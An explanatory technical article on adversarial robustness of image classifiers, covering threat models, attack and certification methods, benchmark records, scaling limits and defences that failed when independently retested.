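# Worst-case robustness of neural networks and the performance guarantees that are possible

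## What worst-case robustness means and how it is measured

A neural network classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match a large set of labelled examples. Engineers then measure the network's accuracy on a test set, which contains examples not used in training. Worst-case robustness is whether an answer stays correct when someone alters the input in the most damaging way that a stated rule allows, and high test accuracy is very weak evidence of it.

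Two groups discovered this independently around 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked programs that classify PDF files as harmless or malicious by counting keywords. Deleting content tends to break a PDF, but adding content is easy, so the attack only added keywords. It chose them using the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the score fastest. Five to ten additions were enough to get malicious files past a linear classifier almost every time. The changes were noticeable, but this didn't matter because the file only had to keep working.

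The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), worked on images and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it misclassified 1.64% of the test digits. They then searched for the smallest change to each image that would make the network misclassify it. An average change of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale where black to white is 1, reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. They also altered photographs by an average of less than two of a pixel's 255 brightness steps, and AlexNet, a much larger network that labels photographs, classified every altered picture shown in the paper as an ostrich.

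### From average risk to worst-case risk

Ordinary training aims at a low average loss, where the loss L is a number that grows as the network's answer f(x) gets further from the right label y:

E[ L(f(x), y) ]

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a maximum inside the average:

E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here δ is a change to the input and S is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker can choose a different δ for each input. Because the measure averages the worst-case loss over inputs, a network with a low worst-case risk may still have some inputs on which an allowed change causes a high loss.

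The set S is the core of the threat model. Biggio and colleagues also specified the attacker's goal and what the attacker knows about the system. This knowledge matters a good deal when robustness is measured by attacking the network. It doesn't affect a proof, which holds for every δ in S however the attacker found it.

Most work on images takes S to be a ball around the input, usually an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every change that moves each pixel value by at most ε, often set to 8/255, or eight brightness steps. The ℓ2 ball contains every change whose Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, is at most ε. Both are stand-ins for the changes that don't alter the correct answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave one argument for a small ball, which is that an 8-bit image discards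 all detail finer than 1/255, so there is no good reason for a classifier to respond to changes smaller than that. Both balls are crude stand-ins, because rotating a photograph slightly moves it a long way in either distance without changing what it depicts. Mądry and colleagues listed better notions of visual similarity as future work.

With a threat model fixed, four accuracies need separate names.

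- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network gets right.
- Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every change in S.
- Empirical robust accuracy is the share still right after some particular set of attacks.
- Certified accuracy is the share that is right and that somebody has proved will stay right within ε.

Robust accuracy measures worst-case robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that an input is both correctly classified and ε-robust, meaning that the classifier gives the same answer at every point within distance ε of the input. At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy.

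### Why random testing misses the worst case

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear classifier to show how many tiny changes add up. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The attacker does the most damage by changing every input by the full ε, in whichever direction its weight makes harmful. If the weights have average size m, this moves the score by ε × m × n. The total movement therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays the same.

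A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Suppose a linear model scores the image, and each of its weights is either +0.01 or −0.01. If each input can change by at most ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, the worst-case change in the score is 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. If each input instead changes by +ε or −ε, chosen independently by a coin flip, the effects mostly cancel. The change in the score then averages zero, with a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.017. The worst-case change is √3,072, or about 55, times this standard deviation.

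Suppose an image scores 0.5 above the threshold. An attacker can flip the answer by changing each value by a little over four brightness steps. Random noise at the full eight steps would have to shift the score by almost 29 standard deviations to do the same, and the chance of that is below one in 10^179 by Hoeffding's inequality for sums of independent terms. A tester who used only random noise would almost certainly never see the answer change.

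The effect also appears in trained classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered by the worst ℓ∞ change of size 0.25. They defended this large ε by arguing that MNIST pixels are practically either ink or no ink. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found that in another linear case, with 2,500 inputs, robustness to random noise was at least 15 times robustness to the worst case.

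Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended this to networks in *Robustness of classifiers*. They proved that if the decision boundary, the surface where the answer switches, is nearly flat close to an input, then reaching it in a random direction takes a change about √d times as long as the shortest one, where d is the number of inputs. For ImageNet photographs, √d is about 400. If an attacker may only combine m randomly chosen directions, the factor falls to √(d/m). On four combinations of network and dataset, with m as small as a hundredth of d, the measured averages were within 10% of that formula. An attacker limited to 1% of the available directions therefore needs a change only about ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible on a photograph.

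It is less clear how well the linear picture describes real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's function is considerably less linear along the straight line from an image towards an adversarial example than along a line in a random direction. This is evidence against linearity as an account of trained networks. It weakens the √d result less, because that result needs only a flat boundary, and a function can have many kinks on the way to a nearly flat boundary. The fragility also does not depend on training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that for most convolutional networks (the classic design for images) with random weights, one gradient step with an ℓ2 size of order ‖x‖/√d flips the answer, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input. Their theorem assumes a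 fixed number of layers and smooth internal functions, and it does not extend to trained weights.

### Robust accuracy lies between an attack and a proof

Checking robust accuracy by brute force is hopeless. With eight steps allowed in either direction, a 3,072-value image has up to 17^3,072 altered versions, roughly 10^3,780. What people can measure is a number on each side:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

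A successful attack produces an altered input that the network gets wrong, which proves that the network is not robust on the original input. If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. In the PDF experiments, neural networks at first looked much safer than the other classifiers. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions where the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, the attack succeeded against the same networks.

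Proofs, by contrast, can underestimate robustness. A verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a given network, typically overestimates the set of scores that changes in S could produce. If the correct label has the highest score throughout this overestimate, no change in S can make the network misclassify the image. Otherwise, the image may be vulnerable to such a change, or the overestimate may be too loose. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes the same bounds in terms of loss, which reverses them: an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and an overestimate gives an upper bound. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, reduces only the lower bound.

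*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives an example on MNIST that shows how much a reported figure can depend on the measuring tool. At most 48% of the images could be robust. One verifier certified 22% on its own. Running a verifier that needs less computation first, and the original one only on the remaining images, raised the certified share to 36%. (In theory the original verifier should have achieved this alone, but its calculation never converged on some images.) The network was the same throughout, so its true robust accuracy, which is unknown, did not change. The paper uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the certified share, which is the reverse of the meaning above.

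The bracket can also be wide for single inputs. On a task with rotated MNIST digits, *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compared the distance within which a proof held with the distance at which an attack first succeeded. The attack distance was mostly two to five times the proven distance, and 3.4 times on average over 82 images. That average excludes another 18 images because the search hit its limit. A ratio of 3.4 could mean a loose proof or a weak attack, and we cannot tell which from the two distances alone.

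### Radii in different distances are not comparable

A robustness figure means little without the distance used to measure changes to the input, because the same radius allows very different sets of changes under different distances. If each of d pixel values changes by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is ε√d. The largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius r therefore has radius r/√d.

An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. A certificate at ℓ2 radius 0.5 therefore covers an ℓ∞ change of 0.5/388, or about 0.0013. That is about a third of one brightness step, less than an ordinary image file can store. The certificate also covers a change of 127 steps to a single value, or of one step to about 16,000 values. It does not cover the usual ℓ∞ threat model, since a change of 8/255 to every value has ℓ2 length 12,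 about 24 times the certified radius. Conversely, the largest ℓ2 ball covered by an ℓ∞ certificate at radius 8/255 also has radius 8/255, or about 0.03.

It is easy to mistakenly compare robustness figures across different norms in a results table. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) lists accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack beside certified accuracy at the same numerical radius in ℓ2. The attack figure is higher in every row, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper calls this a consistency check, not a proof that the certificate covers the attack. It also points out that the attack figure counts only inputs the classifier originally got right, while the certified figure counts all inputs. This difference alone widens the gap.

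### Four things called a guarantee

The strongest kind of guarantee covers every input in a region, meaning that f(x + δ) = f(x) for all δ in S. Verifiers aim to prove this, but each proof applies only to the region around one particular x. Certified accuracy of 60% on 10,000 test images therefore means that 6,000 of those images have a proof. For a new image, the 60% figure provides only a statistical estimate, unless the system computes a certificate for that image too.

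Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, also covers every change in a region, but its certificate has a small chance of being false. The chance exists because the method estimates the vote from a finite sample, so more samples reduce it. It does not depend on which δ the attacker chooses. Brau and colleagues describe the method as certifying "only in probabilistic terms".

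A guarantee about a share of random inputs is much weaker than a worst-case guarantee. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, repeatedly add Gaussian noise to the inputs and look for the smallest bound that the network's average error stays under with, say, 95% probability. This is useful for a noisy sensor, but the linear classifier above would easily pass such a test at noise levels where an attacker could flip its answers at will.

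Other guarantees bound the average loss on every distribution in a set, such as every patient population that differs from the training population by at most a stated amount. If the bound on the error rate is 5%, the model may still fail on up to 5% of inputs, and an attacker can search for them. The largest average loss over the set equals the worst-case risk when the set consists of all distributions that can be made by moving each input by up to ε.

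Even a certificate shows only that a network's answer is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network is confidently wrong at x, a certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. A classifier that always answers "cat" has a certificate of unlimited radius at every input. Certified accuracy avoids this problem on a test set by also checking answers against labels, but a deployed system has no labels. If ε is so large that the correct answer changes inside the ball, a certificate proves that the network makes a mistake somewhere in it.

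## Image classifiers tested by attack

Most published robustness figures for image classifiers are empirical robust accuracies, so they depend on how hard somebody searched for damaging changes. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts by adding a small random change δ to the image x, and then repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
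2. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount α in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Project the result back into the threat model S. For an ℓ∞ ball, this means pulling back any value that is now more than ε from the original.

In symbols, one round is

δ ← proj_S( δ + α × sign(∇L(f(x + δ), y)) )

Suppose ε is 8/255, α is 2/255, and the random start has raised one pixel value by three brightness levels. If raising that value keeps increasing the loss, PGD increases the change to five levels, then seven, then nine, which the projection cuts back to eight. The other pixel values change at the same time, which can flip the gradient's sign, so several rounds usually find a change that increases the loss more than a single round would. But a network's loss has many local peaks, and PGD may climb one that is well below the highest. More rounds and more random starts reduce this risk.

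### Adversarial training

Adversarial training runs this search while the network is learning. The aim is to find the weights that minimise the worst-case risk, which has a maximum over δ inside the average. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with a short PGD run, often ten rounds, and then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The new weights have different weaknesses, so the next batch of images needs a fresh search. This solves the problem only approximately, because PGD may miss the worst change to a training image, and low loss on the training images does not guarantee low loss on new ones.

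The search also takes a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for one adversarial training step at 27 forward passes through the network, compared with about 3 for ordinary training. Making the adversarial examples takes 21 of the 27. Methods with fewer rounds need less computation but risk "catastrophic overfitting", in which the network learns to resist the weak training attack but remains vulnerable to longer searches. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), one such method failed this way in half its runs. A safeguard prevented the failure in all four runs on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Only a multi-step method that used several times as much computation had a better result in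 the comparison.

Many people train classifiers with a loss called TRADES, which adds a penalty, weighted by β, for giving different outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image. When Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) raised β from 2 to 6 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%. Accuracy under attack peaked at 71.3% with β = 3 and was slightly lower at 6 than at 2, so a larger penalty doesn't always increase robustness.

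### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A single attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as a badly chosen step size. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks in sequence and has no settings to tune. Each attack runs only on the images on which the previous ones failed.

- The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It tries to increase cross-entropy, the standard training loss.
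- The second runs the same search on a loss based on the margin, the gap between the top two scores. This loss doesn't change if the network multiplies all its scores by a constant. With cross-entropy, very large scores can make the gradient round to zero and stall the search.
- The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. It succeeds if that change is within ε.
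- The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error.

AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, usually finds somewhat more errors than PGD alone. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a robust vision transformer (a network design that relates patches of an image to each other) classified 52.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly under 100 rounds of PGD and 49.7% under AutoAttack.

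By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked. In response, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests every network with AutoAttack, a standard attack. The alternative was to design an adaptive attack for each defence, which the paper considers very useful but slow, and by definition impossible to standardize. It argues that a standard attack is accurate enough for most networks, provided that the leaderboard restricts what it accepts.

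The leaderboard excludes networks whose gradients with respect to the input are mostly zero, networks that use randomness to answer, and networks that run an optimization loop for each answer. These features often make gradient-based attacks fail without making the network robust, as happened with many defences that were later broken. Entrants must also publish a paper and share the trained network. If somebody finds a stronger attack on an entry, the leaderboard also shows the lower accuracy.

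AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. An attack that doesn't use gradients should rarely beat attacks that do, so such a drop suggests that the gradients are misleading. Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing a network whose inventors had reported an accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced it to 7.4%.

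### The records

The most studied test is CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. The highest RobustBench figure is from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modified the network that Bartoldson and colleagues had trained. The table gives the main steps since Mądry and colleagues. The attacked accuracies are from AutoAttack, except the first, which is from 20 rounds of PGD and is therefore slightly too high.

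| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues, no extra images | 87% | 46% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16, extra images | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16, extra images and better augmentation | 92.23% | 66.58% |
| 2023 | Modified WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
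| 2024 | Amini and colleagues, the same network modified | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues, vision transformer, 50 million synthetic images | 95.76% | 74.97% |

A WideResNet is a convolutional network, and the two numbers after its name give its depth and width. The synthetic images come from generative models trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack rose by about 20 points in the first three years and has risen by fewer than 10 since. After nearly a decade of work, known attacks still defeat the best network on about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images, which are small photographs in ten easy categories.

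Amini and colleagues got their 1.57-point gain without retraining. Before each activation function in the network, they inserted an operator that replaces any value close to its average with that average. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information but give an attacker something to exploit. The network as a whole still has usable gradients, so it doesn't break the RobustBench rule. But the operator has zero gradient in the region it flattens, so part of the gain could come from making the attacker's search harder. An adaptive attack could test this by sending gradients through the operator as if it weren't there.

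On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs, the usual limit is 4/255. MeanSparse also has the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench here, at 62.12%, and its clean accuracy is 78.80%. Progress has been faster than on CIFAR-10. In October 2022, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* reported a new record of 38.61%.

### How far more scale would go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether bigger networks and more data would solve CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, using generators of seven different qualities. They then fitted a formula to the loss under attack, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images:

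loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

For perfect synthetic images, the fit gave A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, so the predicted loss never falls below 0.48. A second fit, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, converts this to a maximum accuracy of about 90%.

The formula implied that earlier record networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% with the same amount of computation as an earlier record holder, which had 267 million weights and reached 70.69%. The group then used more than 10^21 operations to train a network with 366 million weights on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million distinct synthetic images and some real ones. This network raised the record from 71% to 74%.

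Making image classifiers much more robust by scaling alone looks hopeless. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. That is up to a billion times the compute used in their record run.

The 90% ceiling assumes synthetic images with the same statistics as real ones. For one of the best generators the researchers used, the floor on the loss was 0.56, which converts to a ceiling of about 84%. A second formula, fitted to more of the runs, gave a floor of 0.52 for perfect images, or a ceiling of about 87%. All three ceilings extrapolate far beyond the data and describe WideResNets trained with one recipe. Wu and colleagues later got a higher score from a vision transformer with fewer weights and a sixth as many distinct synthetic images. Their result shows that a better design can beat the curve's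 prediction for a given budget, but it doesn't refute the 90% ceiling, which is still about 15 points above the best result.

### When an attack changes the right answer

The predicted ceiling also raised the possibility that some attacked images no longer match their labels. AutoAttack had fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these images and then the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

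The three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average. If they had been right on all the other 7,371, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the formula. The claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels comes from this figure, but it overstates the effect of the attack because the people also made mistakes on the clean versions. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. By that comparison, the attack caused human errors on roughly 6% of the test set.

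Bartoldson and colleagues also defined validity directly, counting an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most of the labellers made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had added something like a bird or a dog to the picture. In the rest, the object had become unrecognisable.

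A score of 100% is therefore the wrong target, because a classifier could reach it only by giving answers that people reject. One that always named what people see would lose about seven points on these attacked images. This ceiling can vary between networks because the attacker makes new images for each one. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that images made to fool robust networks are more likely to fool people, so the share of invalid images may grow as networks improve.

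Invalid images explain only a minority of the failures. Excluding them raises the record network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but the network is still wrong on 1,902 images for which people could see the right answer. The study was very small, and the labellers were colleagues who knew the dataset.

*False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a lower rate of the same problem in much smaller networks. The researchers used a verifier to find altered images within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.03 (nearly 8/255) that changed a network's answer, then checked whether the new answer was reasonable. An ensemble of other classifiers accepted 1.95% of the new answers on CIFAR-10. In a manual check of one network's results, the share was about 5.7%. The comparable figure from Bartoldson and colleagues is about 11%, the share of fooling images on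 which most people made the same mistake as the network. The difference fits the idea that attacks on more robust networks change the right answer more often, although the two groups used different search methods and definitions.

### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy, but seldom give an ordinary network's score for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares each of the 186 adversarially trained networks in four RobustBench categories with the best ordinary network on the same dataset, and with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The gaps below are averages in percentage points. The last column gives the clean and attacked accuracy of the most robust network in each category, which is always a MeanSparse network.

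| Category | Networks | Gap to best | Gap to similar design | Most robust: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | 93.6% / 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | 95.51% / 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | 75.13% / 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | 78.80% / 62.12% |

The comparison with similar designs gives a better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy than the comparison with the best ordinary networks, which often have better designs or more data. The estimate is still rough, because about half of the matches are to a related design rather than the same one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points and the CIFAR-10 gaps grow slightly.

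The best ordinary network on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 0.5% of clean images, and the most robust one misclassifies 6.4%, about 13 times as many. Somebody who rarely faces attackers may reasonably prefer the ordinary network. But the gap has been shrinking. In the table of records, clean accuracy mostly rose along with robustness, and the vision transformer of Wu and colleagues, which is not in Bunzel's comparison, misclassifies 4.2%. Theorems can partly answer whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

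Robust networks' confidence can also match their accuracy less closely. Croce and colleagues found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 points for ℓ∞-trained networks, compared with 4 for an ordinary one. Most of the robust networks were underconfident. Rescaling the confidences closed much but not all of the gap.

### Stronger attacks

If AutoAttack misses many adversarial examples, the records are too high. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) looked for better combinations of attacks. Their attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than for any error within a fixed ε, so one run gives the accuracy at every ε. Starting from an empty set, their algorithm repeatedly added whichever attack improved the results most relative to the computation it used. They chose the combinations using 17 robust networks and tested them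 on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each network.

At the standard ℓ2 limits, the largest combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 networks and lowered accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average. The improvement was largest on one ImageNet network, where accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. At the standard ℓ∞ limits, the new combination left accuracy 0.2 points higher on average than AutoAttack did.

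So the ℓ∞ records are probably close to what current general-purpose attacks can achieve, while some ℓ2 figures are too high. The evidence is weaker because the new combinations are not independent of AutoAttack: they include a modified version of its PGD. All of their attacks also rely on gradients, so on networks with misleading gradients they would miss the same weaknesses that AutoAttack misses.

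The ranking also depends on ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. A network that leads at the benchmark's ε may be a poor choice for someone who expects larger or smaller changes to the images.

### Robustness to other kinds of change

The same experiments show how well robustness to one threat model carries over to others. The table gives the lowest accuracy of each of six CIFAR-10 networks under either AutoAttack or the new combinations. ℓ1 distance is the sum of the changes to all pixel values, and ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels or values that change.

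| Trained against | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (ranked first under ℓ∞) | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.5% |
| ℓ∞ (ResNet-18) | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| ℓ2 (ResNet-18) | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 40.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
| ℓ0 | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The ℓ∞-trained networks did well against ℓ2 changes but almost completely failed against ℓ1 changes. This is partly because an ℓ1 limit of 12 lets an attacker switch 12 of the image's 3,072 values from black to white. Each of those changes is about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit, so ℓ∞ training includes nothing like them. Training against several distances at once gave more even results, but that network was no better under ℓ∞ than the one trained only against ℓ1. The cleanest comparison is between the two ResNet-18 networks, which come from the same research group and have the same basic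 design. Switching from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 training lowered accuracy by 13 points under ℓ∞ and raised it by 39 under ℓ1.

A network's accuracy against ℓ∞ changes doesn't reliably predict how well it will do against other kinds of change. Two ImageNet networks, both trained against ℓ∞ changes, had similar ℓ∞ accuracies of 45.2% and 46.0%, but scored 4.8% and 25.6% against ℓ2 changes of up to 3.0.

Croce and colleagues tested RobustBench networks on CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions, such as noise and blur, which are not designed to cause errors. Robust networks tended to be considerably more accurate than ordinary ones, especially if they had trained against ℓ2 changes. These results are averages over random damage, not worst cases. On images from entirely different datasets, where a good classifier should report low confidence, the ℓ∞-trained networks were worse than ordinary ones at flagging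 unfamiliar images, while the ℓ2-trained networks were about as good as ordinary ones.

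## Robustness claims that failed when others retested them

The people who invent a defence usually also choose the attacks that test it. When other researchers retest the same defence at the same ε, they often measure far lower accuracy. Two studies each retested a batch of defences.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested all nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network but offered no proof. Six failed completely and two held up. The other, Defense-GAN, failed partly, with the attack succeeding on only 45% of MNIST digits.

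Researchers then began to test more carefully, and the share of new defences that came with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether the extra testing had made the claims reliable. They chose 13 defences from three leading conferences, taking only one for each basic idea, and reported on every defence they chose. They defeated all 13, and the inventors of 12 agreed that the attacks worked. The inventors of the other defence didn't reply.

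The table gives some of the accuracies under attack from both studies.

| Retest | Defence | Dataset and limit | Claimed | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| 2018 | The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| 2018 | Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| 2018 | PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
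| 2020 | k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| 2020 | Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| 2020 | Ensemble diversity | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| 2020 | Mixup inference | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |

### Why the original attacks failed

The most common cause of these failures in 2018 was that a defense made the gradient misleading without removing the network's errors. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels a value of 0.68 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising it to 0.71, which the threat model allows, flips the seventh digit. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output and replaced it with a smooth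 ramp only to compute the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong, but following it over many steps reduced accuracy from 50% to zero.

An attacker can get past defences that clean up an image before classifying it by computing gradients as if the clean-up step returned its input unchanged. This worked on PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one. The PixelDefend paper had argued that nobody could compute useful gradients through such a long calculation.

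Randomness causes a different problem. If a defence resizes and pads each image at random, the gradient for one draw may be useless for the next. The inventors of this defence dismissed an attack on a larger number of random patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues simply averaged the gradient over a sample of draws at every step:

∇E[ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/n) × Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

where each tᵢ is one random transformation. Accuracy fell to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

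Mixup inference defends a network by blending each input with random other images. The original evaluation tried to adapt to this by running several separate attacks and averaging the resulting changes, but averaging failed attacks gives another failed attack. The attack has to average over the random blends at every step of its search. When a retest did this, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the underlying network without the defence.

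A loss can also be so jagged that its gradient is valid only over a tiny distance. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a very small change to the image makes the scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image. Their attack using this average reduced the defence's accuracy to 0.16%.

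Some tests stopped too early. The ensemble diversity defence trains several networks to disagree about the wrong labels, and its original evaluation used ten rounds of PGD. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Fifty rounds reduced it to 20%, and 250 rounds to 10%. Three restarts reduced it to 7%, and an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original reduced it to zero.

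Other tests used an attack that did not target the defence's own rule. *The Odds are Odd* flags an image as adversarial if the network's scores change unusually when it adds noise. This catches standard attacks easily, because PGD produces unusually confident wrong answers, and attacks that look for the smallest change stop right beside the decision boundary, where noise flips the answer back. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a change that made all the scores match those of an ordinary image from another class. The claimed detection rate was 71.4%. With the gradient averaged over the noise, their attack reduced it to 0%, below the rate of false alarms on clean images.

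A weak attack does further harm if a defence's inventors also use it for adversarial training, because the network learns to resist only that attack. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training scored 30%, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues scored 47% without the encoding.

### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion-based purification, a newer family of defences, had the same problems. It adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a generative network that works in many small steps, in the hope of removing the attacker's change along with the noise. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against such defences to gradients that vanish or explode over these steps, the memory needed to compute those gradients, and the randomness of the noise.

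Nie and colleagues (2022) reported that DiffPure kept 71.29% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. They attacked the whole process with AutoAttack, using the memory-saving adjoint method to compute gradients. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) questioned whether that method gives the best attack, and their own procedure lowered accuracy to 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024) then used full gradients, more PGD rounds and more averaging over the noise, and reported 45.83% on 512 test images. With so few images, the sampling error is about four points either way, so the first drop of 20 points is much firmer evidence than the second drop of five.

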